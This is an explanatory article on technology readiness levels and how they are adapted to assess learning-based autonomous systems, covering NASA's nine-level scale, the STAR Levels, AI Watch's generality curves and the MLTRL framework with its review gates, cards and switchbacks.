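# Technology readiness levels for trusted autonomy: how staged assurance of learning-based systems differs from hardware readiness scales

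## Technology readiness levels and the vocabulary of trust

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported a basic principle, and by level 9 the finished product has worked in a real mission. NASA devised the scale for space hardware, and space agencies, defence departments and research funders now use it to judge whether a technology is ready to go into a product.

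Several groups have since adapted the scale to autonomous systems, which make some decisions themselves, and to systems that learned their behaviour from data. Maturity is only part of what matters for these systems, because someone also has to hand a decision over to the machine and accept the consequences. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, who work at US space and defence bodies, published the fullest adaptation, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, in 2022. Their STAR Levels rate capability and trust on separate axes.

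According to Hobbs and colleagues, the original scale dates from the 1970s and NASA settled its final nine-level form in the 1990s, though the US Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) dates the formal version to 1989. The Department of Defense wrote its own guide in 2003, followed by the Department of Energy in 2004 and the European Space Agency in 2008, according to NASA (2023). Europe's space standards body, ECSS (2017), adopted ISO 16290, the international standard for the levels, with very few changes. The European Commission also advised the research projects it funds to use the scale, according to a blog's reference entry, A Medley of Potpourri's *Technology readiness level* (2019).

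### The nine levels

NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's systems engineering directive, takes precedence over any other NASA directive on what each readiness level means. Its definitions refer to three types of test environment. A laboratory environment is not designed to reproduce the conditions of use, so a test there shows only that the principle works. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions of use that stress the new technology, such as cold, vacuum or launch vibration, and may omit the rest. The operational environment is where the technology will actually be used, which for flight hardware means space.

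The item being tested also changes as the readiness level rises. A breadboard demonstrates only function, without regard to final shape, and often uses off-the-shelf parts. A brassboard uses as much of the final product as possible and runs under simulated operating conditions. A prototype has the form, fit and function of the final product at a representative scale.

| Level | Test setting | NASA's definition | Exit criterion: what the team must document |
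|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Basic principles observed and reported | Peer-reviewed research behind the idea |
| 2 | None yet | Technology concept and/or application formulated | A description of the application, its feasibility and its benefit |
| 3 | Laboratory | Analytical and experimental proof-of-concept of critical function and/or characteristic | Results that bear out predictions of key parameters |
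| 4 | Laboratory | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | Test results that agree with analysis; a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Relevant | Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with analysis; what scaling up will require |
| 6 | Relevant | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with analysis |
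| 7 | Operational | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | Test results that agree with analysis |
| 8 | Tests and analysis that qualify the final product for operation | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | Test results that verify the analysis |
| 9 | Operational, on a real mission | Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations | Results from the mission |

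The exit criterion hardly changes from level 4 to level 8. Measured performance must agree with what the analysis predicted, while the test article and its surroundings become more realistic at each level. Passing these levels therefore depends on predictions precise enough for a test to show them wrong.

The step from level 7 to level 8 is slightly odd because a level 7 prototype has to work in the actual operating environment, while a finished spacecraft can reach level 8 on the ground. NASA's examples of level 8 are the Cassini and Galileo probes after qualification and before flight. At this level, the product is in its final configuration, and the team has finished testing how long any parts that may wear out or drift will last.

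NASA describes each level for software as well. At level 2, programmers have coded the basic principles and experimented with synthetic data. At level 6, a prototype handles full-scale, realistic problems, and by level 7 most bugs are gone. Level 8 requires thorough debugging, finished manuals and training documents, and complete verification (checking that the product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does the job its users wanted). A shorter NASA table, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, uses "operational" in its level 6 heading where the directive uses "relevant", but the directive takes precedence.

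### A star tracker on the way up

A star tracker photographs the stars and matches the pattern against a stored catalogue to compute which way a spacecraft is pointing. In the early 2000s, Draper Laboratory developed a low-power one for NASA called the Inertial Stellar Compass. It combined a star camera with tiny silicon gyroscopes, drew about 3.5 watts, and had to be accurate to 0.1 degree on each axis. The levels given below for its early development steps are an interpretation, but the final level 8 is the developers' own figure.

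*The Inertial Stellar Compass (ISC)* (Brady, Buckley and colleagues, 2003) describes a design and a set of error models, with some hardware already on the bench, which is roughly level 3. For bad conditions, with the sensor at 40°C and the spacecraft turning at a quarter of a degree per second, the camera model predicted errors of 55 arc-seconds in roll and 47 in pitch and yaw, within the camera's allowance of 100 (a degree is 3,600 arc-seconds).

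Bench tests with an early version of the camera, which had a Canon lens on a simple adapter, look like level 4. Brady, Buckley and Tillier (2004) report in *Ground Validation of the Inertial Stellar Compass* that the team tested three nominally identical sensor chips and found measurable differences between them. The team rejected one because it was sensitive to temperature and another because two adjacent bad pixels might be mistaken for a star.

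For levels 5 and 6 the team had to reproduce parts of the space environment on the ground. They put the flight camera in a vacuum chamber with an artificial star shining through a window, and the focal length shortened exactly as expected. A rate table, which turns at known speeds, supplied motion. To test with real stars, the team took the instrument to observatory sites in Westford, Massachusetts, at night, and while there they warmed the base with a hair dryer to see how temperature affected sensitivity. When a measurement disagreed with a model, the engineers investigated, and several times they found a minor error in the model.

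One of these tests also shows what a substitute environment can miss. The camera's lens was unusually wide, and the designers feared that direct sun might damage the sensor. A realistic test would have needed a solar simulator shining into a vacuum chamber, so they settled for taking the camera outdoors on a clear June day. The camera was not damaged. But the atmosphere weakens sunlight and moving air carries heat away, and Brady and colleagues concede that the margin in space remained unknown.

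The compass launched on a Minotaur I rocket on 16 December 2006, according to the launch record of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). *Space Validation of the Inertial Stellar Compass*, a conference paper, later reported that Draper had validated it in flight.

Brady and colleagues had planned the flight to show that the instrument had reached level 8. Under NASA's current definitions, one could argue for level 7, since the directive lists technology demonstrations in space among its examples of that level. The agency's 2005 wording, reproduced in the National Academies' *Definition of Technology Readiness Levels*, better supports level 8, which then meant demonstration "in an operational environment", a phrase missing from the current definition. If an instrument that plainly worked can be placed at either level, a single number quoted in a proposal warrants further questions.

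A technology readiness level also depends on the use as much as on the device. NASA rates current star trackers at levels 7 to 9 in its survey of small-spacecraft technology, but cautions that a rating may vary with the payload, the mission and the environment in which performance was demonstrated.

### How an assessment produces the number

Agencies assign readiness levels through technology readiness assessments. Much of the federal government applies the scale mainly through these assessments, according to *Technology Readiness Levels* by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The assessments are meant to save money and time. Technologies less mature than they should have been have caused delays and cost increases, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020).

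An assessment concentrates on the critical technologies, roughly those that the system cannot do without and that are either new or used in a new way. GAO recommends a five-step procedure, from choosing the team and identifying those technologies to using the findings. Under the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance*, the programme manager conducts the assessment with help from an independent team of experts. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering then draws on the result when advising the official who decides, at Milestone B, whether a major programme may enter full development. The programme manager therefore has a stake in a high score, and the independent experts are the main check on this conflict of interest.

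A NASA project first assesses its technology readiness while still settling its requirements and concept, and updates the assessment at later status reviews. Under the directive, teams can use other measures of maturity but are expected to map the results back to TRLs, which matters for anyone proposing a new scale. Assessments can be broad, as in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, where Leete, Romero and colleagues report on fourteen science instruments.

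Practice has not always been consistent, or at least NASA thought it needed work. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook describes a 2014 agency-wide study that produced numerous findings on how the agency used the levels and ran assessments, along with clarifications on how to interpret the levels. A best practices guide by Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) followed.

### Readiness, autonomy, qualification and certification

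An autonomous system's readiness level describes how well developed the machine is, and is separate from its level of autonomy, which describes how the work is divided between a person and the machine. Discussions of a system's maturity tend to turn into discussions of how autonomous it is.

The best-known autonomy scale is the driving scale from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, which runs from 0 to 5. As Hobbs and colleagues summarise it, the human is in primary control at levels 0 to 2, with help from features such as emergency braking, lane centring or adaptive cruise control. At levels 3 and 4, the automation is in primary control under limited conditions. The human in a level 3 car may still have to take over when prompted, while a level 4 car may have no steering wheel. A level 5 car can drive safely under all conditions.

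A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Lane centring has worked for years in ordinary cars, so it is at TRL 9 despite being low on the autonomy scale. A level 5 car that exists only as an algorithm in a simple simulation is at the top of the autonomy scale but only at about TRL 3.

Qualification is a set of tests on a design. In the definition Hobbs and colleagues take from NASA's handbook, engineers push the design to the extremes of the conditions it should face and check that it still works with the expected margins. The plan for the Inertial Stellar Compass included ten thermal cycles in vacuum, and vibration and shock tests at levels set for an Ariane 5 launch. A team qualifies a design once, however many units it builds, unless the design changes.

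Certification is an audit in which an authority reviews the team's accumulated evidence and decides whether the design may fly or enter service. Qualification supplies part of that evidence and brings a product to TRL 8, but the authority grants the certificate for a stated use, so a technology can have a long record of success in one setting and still lack approval for another.

### Trust and trustworthiness

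None of the nine exit criteria mentions anyone's confidence in the product. This omission matters little for a star tracker, but it matters more when the product makes choices that a person used to make. The adapted scales need a few more terms to address it.

Hobbs and colleagues use "trust" to mean a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system. Trustworthiness is the system's actual competence for the authority it has been given, taking into account the possible consequences of its actions. The same software might be trustworthy enough to suggest a manoeuvre to an operator but not to carry one out alone.

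A household smoke alarm shows how trust can differ from trustworthiness. Suppose the alarm's sensor fails but its green light stays on. The family trusts the alarm as much as before, though it is no longer trustworthy. Next door, a family has stopped trusting its alarm and removed the battery because burnt toast set it off, even though that alarm is trustworthy.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness, and neither household has it. Researchers on automation call the first family's error misuse, relying on a machine where it is unfit for the job, and the second family's disuse, rejecting a machine that would have served them. Both cost something, so a scheme that merely pushed trust upwards would be a bad one. (What makes people trust a machine in the first place has a research literature of its own.)

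Understandability is the degree to which a given person finds a system's behaviour traceable and logical. Hobbs and colleagues chose the word as a plainer substitute for "transparency", the usual technical term. Understandability depends on the person, so a designer may be able to follow every step of a program that baffles its operator.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in ordinary software. The Inertial Stellar Compass's software had no learned component. Its engineers wrote the equations that correct the gyroscopes and used a published algorithm to identify stars. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, work through the example of a hypothetical spacecraft that uses a neural network to dock with another. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it makes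 many attempts in simulation and a numerical reward strengthens whatever worked. Engineers choose the reward and the simulator, but training produces the rule that steers the spacecraft.

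## Why a hardware scale misjudges learning-based autonomy

The Inertial Stellar Compass suited the readiness scale because its engineers could list the conditions it would meet in orbit and calculate its errors from equations. An instrument that passed a vacuum test in March would very likely pass the same test in June. The compass also measured only where the spacecraft was pointing, so people still decided where it went.

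Learned components break each of these assumptions to some degree. Hobbs and colleagues give three reasons why readiness levels fit space autonomy badly: its capabilities are intangible, it takes over authority that people used to hold, and engineers cannot fully reproduce space on Earth. These reasons apply to any autonomous software, including hand-written programs. Training adds another difficulty because it is hard to predict which inputs will make the component fail.

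### Listing the conditions of use

Levels 5 and 6 require a test in the relevant environment, so engineers have to choose which conditions to reproduce. The choice is manageable for a camera because they know from physics and decades of flights what harms cameras in orbit. A few tests at the extremes can also cover a whole range of conditions, since an instrument that works at the coldest and hottest temperatures it will meet will almost certainly work in between.

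A neural network that works at both extremes of a condition is not guaranteed to work between them. It might recognise a docking port in full sun and in deep shadow, but miss it at an intermediate sun angle when an antenna's shadow falls across the port. A network is most likely to fail in conditions its training data did not cover, and these cannot be neatly ordered from mild to harsh.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that a model in a military system might reach TRL 7, with a prototype working in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution, the range of cases its training data represents. The paper's examples include target recognition that works in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision system trained mostly on desert that struggles in jungle. A single field demonstration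 in a clear desert would expose neither weakness. The paper adds that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so one demonstration reveals more about them.

Those examples are illustrative, but the problem has been measured in facial recognition. According to Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, the face collections that developers commonly used for training and testing were up to 90% white and up to 75% male. The US standards institute NIST found that false match rates varied by a factor of up to 100 with race. The systems' accuracy therefore depended on who was in front of the camera, which the popular benchmarks barely tested.

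Some definitions of autonomy cover unknown conditions, which no test plan can list. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, the interagency study by Jones, Stafford and colleagues that preceded the STAR Levels, defines autonomy to include appropriate behaviour under "known, unknown, and variable conditions".

The problem is worse in space because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, ground facilities cannot completely reproduce its radiation, gravity and dust. A test in orbit is expensive, and a collision there could scatter debris that causes further collisions, so agencies have good reason not to launch a prototype just to see whether it works. Jones and colleagues condensed 54 gaps in current capability into 11, many of which pointed to the need for a safe place to develop and test autonomous space systems.

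The compass team also faced this difficulty, because it could not reproduce unfiltered sunlight. But the difficulty is more serious for a controller trained in simulation. If the simulated physics is slightly wrong, training will fit the controller to the wrong physics, and a test in the same simulator will not show the error.

### Measuring something that has no mass

Teams developing space hardware can track size, weight and power from one readiness level to the next. Hobbs and colleagues argue that autonomy is harder to track because what matters is the quality of its decisions and their outcomes. It also depends on which data, signals and commands arrive, how often, and in what condition. A network's memory footprint and processing time matter on a small spacecraft, but they don't show whether it will choose a safe approach path.

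A trained network also lacks the physical build stages that hardware goes through. An assessor can tell a breadboard from a prototype by looking at it, but cannot judge a network's maturity by its appearance. The network is a file of numbers, and the file on a researcher's workstation may be nearly the same one that later flies.

Learning-based autonomy also undermines, less obviously, the exit criterion that test results must agree with analysis. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) says that the analysis at level 6 should predict how the key performance figures, and the factors that limit the product's life, vary with the operating environment. The predictions come from physical principles and fairly simple equations, which the team then validates against tests. The compass's error models were of this kind.

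No comparable equation relates a docking network's weights to its error at a given distance and closing speed. The team could instead measure the success rate in one batch of simulated dockings and predict a similar rate in the next. This is a legitimate prediction, and NASA's description of high-fidelity analysis includes statistical methods. But it holds only while the second batch resembles the first, so the team again faces the problem of listing the conditions. Agreement between test and prediction is therefore weaker evidence for the network than it was for the compass.

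### Results that go out of date

Hardware ages too, and NASA's guidance allows for it. Where lifetime is critical, a team identifies the life-limiting parts at level 4, tests how they fail at level 5, verifies at level 6 that the technology can withstand those effects, and completes life tests by level 8. This works because wear happens inside the product, where engineers can measure it.

A trained network can become less reliable even though its weights do not wear out, because the world around it changes, sometimes very fast. In March 2020 people began covering their faces, and recognition systems with good records faced inputs that their developers had never planned for, although nothing in the systems had broken. NIST tested about 200 algorithms on border-crossing photographs with masks added digitally. Algorithms from after the start of the pandemic did better than earlier ones but still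 failed to authenticate between 10% and 40% of the masked images. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put recognition of masked faces at TRL 4, while some large surveillance systems were operating at TRL 9.

The developers may also change the component themselves. Browne and Bailey warn that retraining can alter a model's behaviour and that its performance can drift, so a system that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready". This is hard to reconcile with qualification, which a team performs once unless the design changes. A team that retrains every month would have to requalify every month if retraining counts as a design change. If it counts as maintenance instead, the rating soon applies to a model that is no longer in use.

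Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do say that TRL 9 need not be the end point. General use may reveal flaws or safety problems, and the developers may have to withdraw the system and reconsider one or more of its levels. So a rating can fall under the original scale, but the definitions contain nothing to prompt the review. (Scales written for machine learning include a planned return to an earlier level, called a switchback.)

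### Old parts in new systems

Reusing a proven part saves money, but space engineers do not assume that the part keeps its readiness level. Under NASA's guidance, a component tested in isolation can reach TRL 5 at most, and a system can rank no higher than its least mature new element. An ECSS handbook has a table on how maturity transfers when a project reuses technology.

Beauchamp and Frerking describe an exception that matters for learned components. A system can reach TRL 6 without being tested as a whole if each new part has reached level 5 against the system's requirements. Analysis must also show that the interfaces between the parts are standard engineering and that no new behaviour emerges when the parts work together. This seems reasonable for a pump or a radio, but a standard interface guarantees little for a network. The compass team's nominally identical sensor chips turned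 out to differ, so a network trained on images from one chip could perform worse on images from another, even if they arrived in the right format.

Language software is a more extreme case. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) describes a trial of sixteen existing tools, including the text-processing library spaCy, on maintenance data from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tools received no extra training for the task, and their accuracy was so low that the researchers rated them all at TRL 1 or 2.

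The researchers also marked tools down for poor documentation and awkward installation. Under NASA's definitions, level 2 describes a speculative application, so it is an odd rating for software that anyone can download and run. It would be more natural to say that the tools were mature for other kinds of text and immature for maintenance records, but a single rating per tool cannot express both.

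### Who supplies the judgement

Hobbs and colleagues argue that readiness levels assume a human controller. A human operator has values, ethics and an understanding of context that an engineered controller lacks, and organisations rely on these without writing them into the requirements. An assessor could safely rate a product by itself because a person would stand between its output and the consequences. Autonomy gives the machine some of that person's authority but not their trustworthiness. This is their main argument for treating trust as a separate dimension of readiness.

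How much authority moves to the system depends on the task. Jones and colleagues used an existing taxonomy that divides work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, with a scale of automation for each. The compass acquires and analyses information, while the docking network would do all four if it flew without an operator's approval.

Several groups have to decide whether to rely on the technology. Hobbs and colleagues name its proponents, the engineers and testers, the mission's operators, and the people who want the mission's results. A test report that satisfies an engineer may not be enough for an operator who will be held responsible if the spacecraft is lost.

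Driver assistance shows what a technology readiness level can miss. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated SAE level 2 driving automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, at TRL 9. The rating fit the TRL definitions, since these systems were established commercial products in everyday use. But it did not reflect whether drivers trusted the systems appropriately, and the same paper noted that some had relied too heavily on Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, with fatal consequences. Browne and Bailey describe the opposite failure, in which operators ignore a capable targeting assistant, which makes it useless. They would therefore add human readiness to the scale, as one of five new criteria.

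### How readiness falls as the task widens

According to the *AI Watch* report, robots that vacuumed floors were at TRL 9 in 2022 and robots that could clean a home were at TRL 1, though both would fit under the heading "home cleaning robots".

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues deal with this by plotting readiness against generality, the breadth of tasks and conditions a technology can handle. For each technology, they define a series of generality levels, each containing everything in the level below. They then give each level its own TRL on the original nine-point scale, based on the best system they can find. A panel of specialists reviewed the results.

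Cleaning robots have three levels of generality. The narrowest covers a single task that does not require handling varied objects, such as vacuuming, mopping or washing windows. Because the task is narrow, the designer can build a round machine that stays on the floor, avoids stairs and does not need to recognize a vase. Such robots have been on sale for years.

The middle level is still a single task, but one that involves handling household objects, such as folding laundry or lifting ornaments and putting them back. Clothes vary in shape and beds vary in size and position, so the robot needs dexterity and a much better understanding of its surroundings. Prototypes could fold laundry and iron, and the report rated this level TRL 3. The widest level is one robot that does many chores, and the report found no evidence to support a rating above TRL 1. Robotics has advanced since then, so the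 ratings are out of date, but they still show how much a single requirement can matter, since adding object handling lowered the rating from TRL 9 to TRL 3.

A steep fall in such a curve may mean that the wider task needs new fundamental research. A curve that stays flat at the middle levels suggests that the obstacle may be safety, usability or public expectations, which more research on the basic technique would not necessarily remove.

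A self-driving system's rating can depend on the conditions in which it operates. Each automated system has an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, such as road type, speed, light and weather. In one of the report's examples, the same lane-keeping system counts as SAE level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain, fog or snow. A readiness level quoted without these conditions could refer to any of these three cases.

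One weakness of the method is that it has no standard scale of generality, so the analysts devise one for each technology, and others might draw the lines elsewhere. The analysts also do not always follow their own rule about the best system. They rated SAE level 4 driving between TRL 4 and 7, most commonly 5, although Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. They called that service one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving, but noted its small fleet and very structured setting, and gave weight to the lack of legal frameworks for commercial use. Someone rating only technical maturity would probably have scored level 4 higher.

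Still, the central finding seems hard to dispute. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) turn it into a rule that assessors should rate a project at the breadth it claims for itself. If a team has evidence from one warehouse but claims to handle any warehouse, it receives the level its evidence supports for the broad claim, which will usually be lower than the level for the one warehouse. If the team limits its claim to that warehouse, the assessor rates only that claim. This removes much of the incentive for teams to claim a wider range of settings than they have tested.

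### Whether the original scale would do

Perhaps all this shows only that people should apply the original scale properly, since assessors have dealt with software for a long time. NASA's table has a software column, GAO's guide reprints separate software scales from the Department of Defense (2009) and NASA (2013), and the ECSS handbook links readiness levels to the status of software development.

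NASA's software column is of limited help because it treats maturity largely as a matter of integration, documentation and removing bugs. A network may miss a target in fog even though its code runs as the programmers intended, because its training images contained no fog. The column does not mention training data at any level. The agency's 2020 best practices guide leaves out software altogether, and Beauchamp and Frerking note that the software levels were not standard among software engineers.

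A strict reading of "relevant environment" is a better defence of the scale. If a team must reproduce whatever stresses the new technology, then tests at levels 5 and 6 should include fog, camouflage and unfamiliar terrain, and Browne and Bailey's hypothetical model should never have reached level 7. Their complaint would then be about lax assessment. Assessment has been uneven even for hardware. Beauchamp and Frerking list technologists who overestimated readiness, flight projects that were too averse to risk, and NASA centres that differed from one another. NASA responded with clearer definitions and a standard procedure, and kept its nine levels. Its guidance also ties every rating to stated requirements, which from level 6 upwards must be those of a specific mission. A team that followed this guidance strictly could not rate a general cleaning robot as ready based on evidence from a vacuum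 cleaner.

*AI Watch* does not keep the strict reading, though. Its version of level 5 describes the relevant environment as typical and "not necessarily stressing", which is close to the opposite of NASA's meaning. Even under the strict reading, somebody still has to work out what stresses the network, which takes far more trials than a hardware test.

At least one autonomous system, terrain-relative navigation, has nevertheless advanced through the original scale and been used on Mars. It compares pictures taken during a descent with a map made from orbit, so that a lander can steer away from hazards. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, the idea was at TRL 1 in 1989. It reached TRL 4 in 2007 with data from a sounding rocket, and TRL 6 in 2015 after helicopter tests. Later that year it guided a rocket to two pinpoint landings on Earth, which brought it to TRL 7. In 2021 it helped land NASA's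 rover in Jezero Crater, within five metres of the target according to Hobbs and colleagues.

This is good evidence that autonomy alone does not make the scale fail. But terrain-relative navigation was an unusually favorable case. Engineers wrote its matching procedure and had a map of the landing site beforehand. The job lasted only minutes, so there was no time for the environment to change or for anyone to retrain the system.

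New scales also have a drawback, which their designers acknowledge. Hobbs and colleagues cite the argument that readiness levels lose meaning and cause confusion as they spread beyond space, then review seven other kinds of readiness or commitment level. Level 7 on the manufacturing scale means a demonstration in a setting representative of production, while on the commercialisation scale it means that the customer has a plan to acquire the product. The machine learning scale starts at 0, and the manufacturing scale runs to 10. Vasquez and colleagues survey several more scales, including one with eleven levels. At least three schemes now share the abbreviation AIRL, including their own.

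So many scales already exist that a new one should need a justification. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine levels and added an axis, and Hobbs and colleagues say that the STAR Levels are not meant to replace TRLs. Strict assessors could probably handle test conditions and reused parts within the existing definitions. They would struggle much more with results that expire and with the transfer of authority, because level 9, even on the strictest reading, does not cover when to test again or whether the operators accept the system.

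## Readiness levels for machine learning: gates, reviews and steps back

The Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) include rules for when a team must test a system again. Lavin and Renard (2020) sketched the scale in a short workshop paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) worked it out in full in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. The capability axis of the STAR Levels borrows from MLTRL.

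They complained that teams usually take a pretrained model, adjust it on their own data and rush to deploy it, with very little in between. NASA's process would slow such a team down, but they consider it overkill for most machine learning. So they kept the numbered levels and the reviews, and rewrote nearly everything else. They think part of their process may be enough for a simple model.

The 2020 version, by Lavin and Renard, already had reviews, a summary card for each component and the option of going back a level. The 2022 version added data requirements for every level and named several kinds of backward step. It also added an ethics checklist to every review, whereas the 2020 version had only suggested an ethics review at level 4.

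### What each level requires

NASA's definitions depend on the test article and the test environment, while the MLTRL definitions depend on the data, the code and the people who have to agree. The last column of the table gives the nearest ordinary TRL, as matched by Vasquez and colleagues.

| MLTRL | Data | Work and code | What the team must show, and to whom | Nearest TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
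| 0 First principles | None required, but the team considers what it could get | Reading, mathematics, whiteboard sketches | Sound hypotheses and a research plan, to the research lead alone | 1 |
| 1 Goal-oriented research | A sample, real or synthetic | Small experiments on single properties; quick, rough code | Scientific rigour, to fellow researchers | 2 |
| 2 Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Trials in a testbed; a formal requirements document | Reproducible support for the earlier research claims (panel unspecified) | 3 |
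| 3 System development | Much as at level 2, with subsets reserved for testing | Prototype code with unit and integration tests | Sound software practice and version control; engineers join the panel | 4 |
| 4 Proof of concept | Real, representative data from the intended use | Demonstration in a real scenario | Usefulness in at least one application, data quality, privacy and security; product managers and domain experts join | 5 |
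| 5 Capability | Much as at level 4, on a larger scale | The model becomes a module of a larger application | Completed research requirements and draft product requirements that stakeholders accept | 6 |
| 6 Application development | Adversarial examples and data from new sources | Product-quality code | Code quality, product requirements and legal compliance | 7 |
| 7 Integration | A fixed comparison set; checks for data errors | Connection to existing production systems | Adequate data pipelines and test suites | 7 |
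| 8 Mission-ready | Automatic logging of data and performance | Final form, under expected conditions | Validation of every requirement, to representatives of all stakeholders | 8 |
| 9 Deployment | Continuous monitoring for drift | Maintenance and updates | Continued good performance, to owners and stakeholders at regular intervals | 9 |

Lavin and colleagues want early code to be rough. At level 1 they discourage full test coverage so that teams can run experiments quickly. But they insist on version numbers for code, models and datasets from the start, because a team that doesn't know which data produced which model cannot repeat its own results.

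The evidence changes most at level 4. Synthetic data and public benchmarks are good enough before then, but level 4 requires real data from the intended use and different metrics. For example, a researcher might report precision across a whole dataset, while someone using a recommendation system cares how many of the top few suggestions are wrong.

At level 5, the research group hands its work to a product team. Lavin and colleagues want this gate to be hard to pass because passing it commits money and staff. They say teams often skip it.

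Most of the tests designed for learned components come at levels 6 to 8. At level 6, developers of the hypothetical docking network would search for small changes to an image that make it miss the port, and try it on images from unfamiliar cameras. At level 7 they would add metamorphic tests, which check that related inputs produce suitably related outputs. For example, mirroring an image from left to right should also mirror the estimated position of the port, and developers can test this without knowing the correct position. They would also compare each new version of the network with the last on a fixed "golden dataset". At level 8 they would run the network in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs and computes commands that are not executed.

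The developers would still have the problem of listing the conditions of use. Lavin and colleagues concede that a team cannot anticipate everything that will occur in real data, and they recommend shadow testing largely for this reason.

### Gates and cards

Each level ends in a gated review, a meeting where named reviewers use written criteria to decide whether work may move on. The team presents its results alongside the requirements, and the reviewers either pass the component or give the team a list of tasks.

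The panel grows because people from different fields notice different things. CAMS, a NASA project, uses hundreds of CCTV cameras to look for meteors, and its developers had to teach a model to ignore planes, clouds and the eyes of cats looking into the lens. The level 4 panel included machine learning researchers, engineers, domain scientists and product managers. Lavin and colleagues credit the panel with helping the team find and overcome problems caused by unbalanced data.

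To direct the reviewers' attention, the team gives each requirement a risk score:

risk = probability of failure × value

The value is a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose the docking network has a 2% chance of misjudging its closing speed, and the team values that function at 10. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.2, the same as for a display valued at 1 with a 20% chance of failing. Some people will object to treating those risks as equal, and nobody knows a learned component's failure probability well. The score is probably better for prompting discussion in the review than for resolving disagreements.

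The criteria are also loose, in that they specify what a panel must examine but mostly let each organisation decide what standard the work must meet. The process does not require a reviewer from outside the organisation, whereas a US defence assessment brings in independent experts as a check on the programme manager.

When a component leaves level 0, the team starts a TRL card to record its state and updates the card as the component advances. The card lists the component's owners, reviewers, current level and version numbers. It also records knowledge that developers tend to keep in their heads, such as modelling assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases in which the component fails.

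The framework's public repository, *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, contains a template and two completed cards. One is a level 8 card for software that points solar panels. According to the card, in very rare simulated cases the software turns the two halves of the field by different angles, then turns them back at the next step. Adding random noise to several motors fixed the problem.

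### From curved geometry to brain tissue

One of Lavin and colleagues' own cases began at level 0 with no application in mind. The researchers were studying how to represent images as points in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Such a space suits branching hierarchies, and when they placed unlabelled data in it, the arrangement of the points reflected the data's hidden hierarchy. At level 2 they made synthetic data with known features, and the method showed promise for detecting abnormal images.

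Between levels 3 and 5 they settled on two uses, finding defects in metal surfaces and helping neuropathologists examine slides of brain tissue for cancer. The reviews led to requirements that an accuracy target alone would not have covered, including confidence scores and a continuing role for a human expert. Reviewers also worried that users might submit mostly the slides they found difficult, which would gradually skew the data the system received.

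The neuropathology card at level 4 appears in an earlier version of the paper, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. The card's entries include the following.

| Card entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and level | Neuropathology Copilot v1.0, level 4 |
| Results | Accuracy above 0.97 on the five main brain cancer types; about one second per slide on two graphics processors |
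| Data | Includes an open dataset and version 1.0 of a pilot set from BioLab |
| Key assumption | Training and production images come from exactly the same sensor or sensors |
| Caveat | A new imaging source means retraining the full model |
| Intended use | Only with a human expert in the loop; not yet validated for other diseases |

The assumption about the sensor is perhaps the most useful entry, because if a hospital bought a new slide scanner, anyone with the card could see that the results no longer applied. But the card is at least partly an illustration, since it lists S. Wozniak as the production owner and S. Jobs as the reviewer.

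The medical work split at level 6. Product development continued while researchers went back to improve the data processing with advice from clinicians, and a pharmaceutical company later took on the integration. The metal inspection software reached level 9, then made a planned return to level 4. Differences in data between sites had upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the developers built calibration into their automated testing and release process. They later added inspection from video.

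### Switchbacks

A switchback is a planned return to an earlier level. Unlike in the ordinary cycle of retraining and testing, the component loses its rating and must meet the requirements and pass the reviews for each level again.

Lavin and colleagues sort switchbacks by cause. A discovery switchback follows a technical surprise, as when a vision algorithm at level 6 turns out to need a better camera than the product will have and returns to level 3. A panel decides on a review switchback, often for business reasons such as a shift in funding. An embedded switchback is built into the process, such as the return from level 4 to level 2 for further research.

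Under the most demanding embedded switchback, a team that changes any component of a deployed system must go back to level 7 or earlier. Elsewhere Lavin and colleagues say the embedded switchback from deployment goes to level 4, but they don't explain how the two descriptions relate. Presumably small improvements go back to level 7 and more ambitious ones go back further.

In principle, this rule settles whether monthly retraining is maintenance or a new design. It doesn't mention retraining, but a retrained network is surely a changed component, so it would return to level 7 and then face the full panel at level 8 every month. Automated tests could make level 7 manageable. Assembling all the stakeholders twelve times a year would be harder, and a team under pressure might well decide that retraining didn't count as a change.

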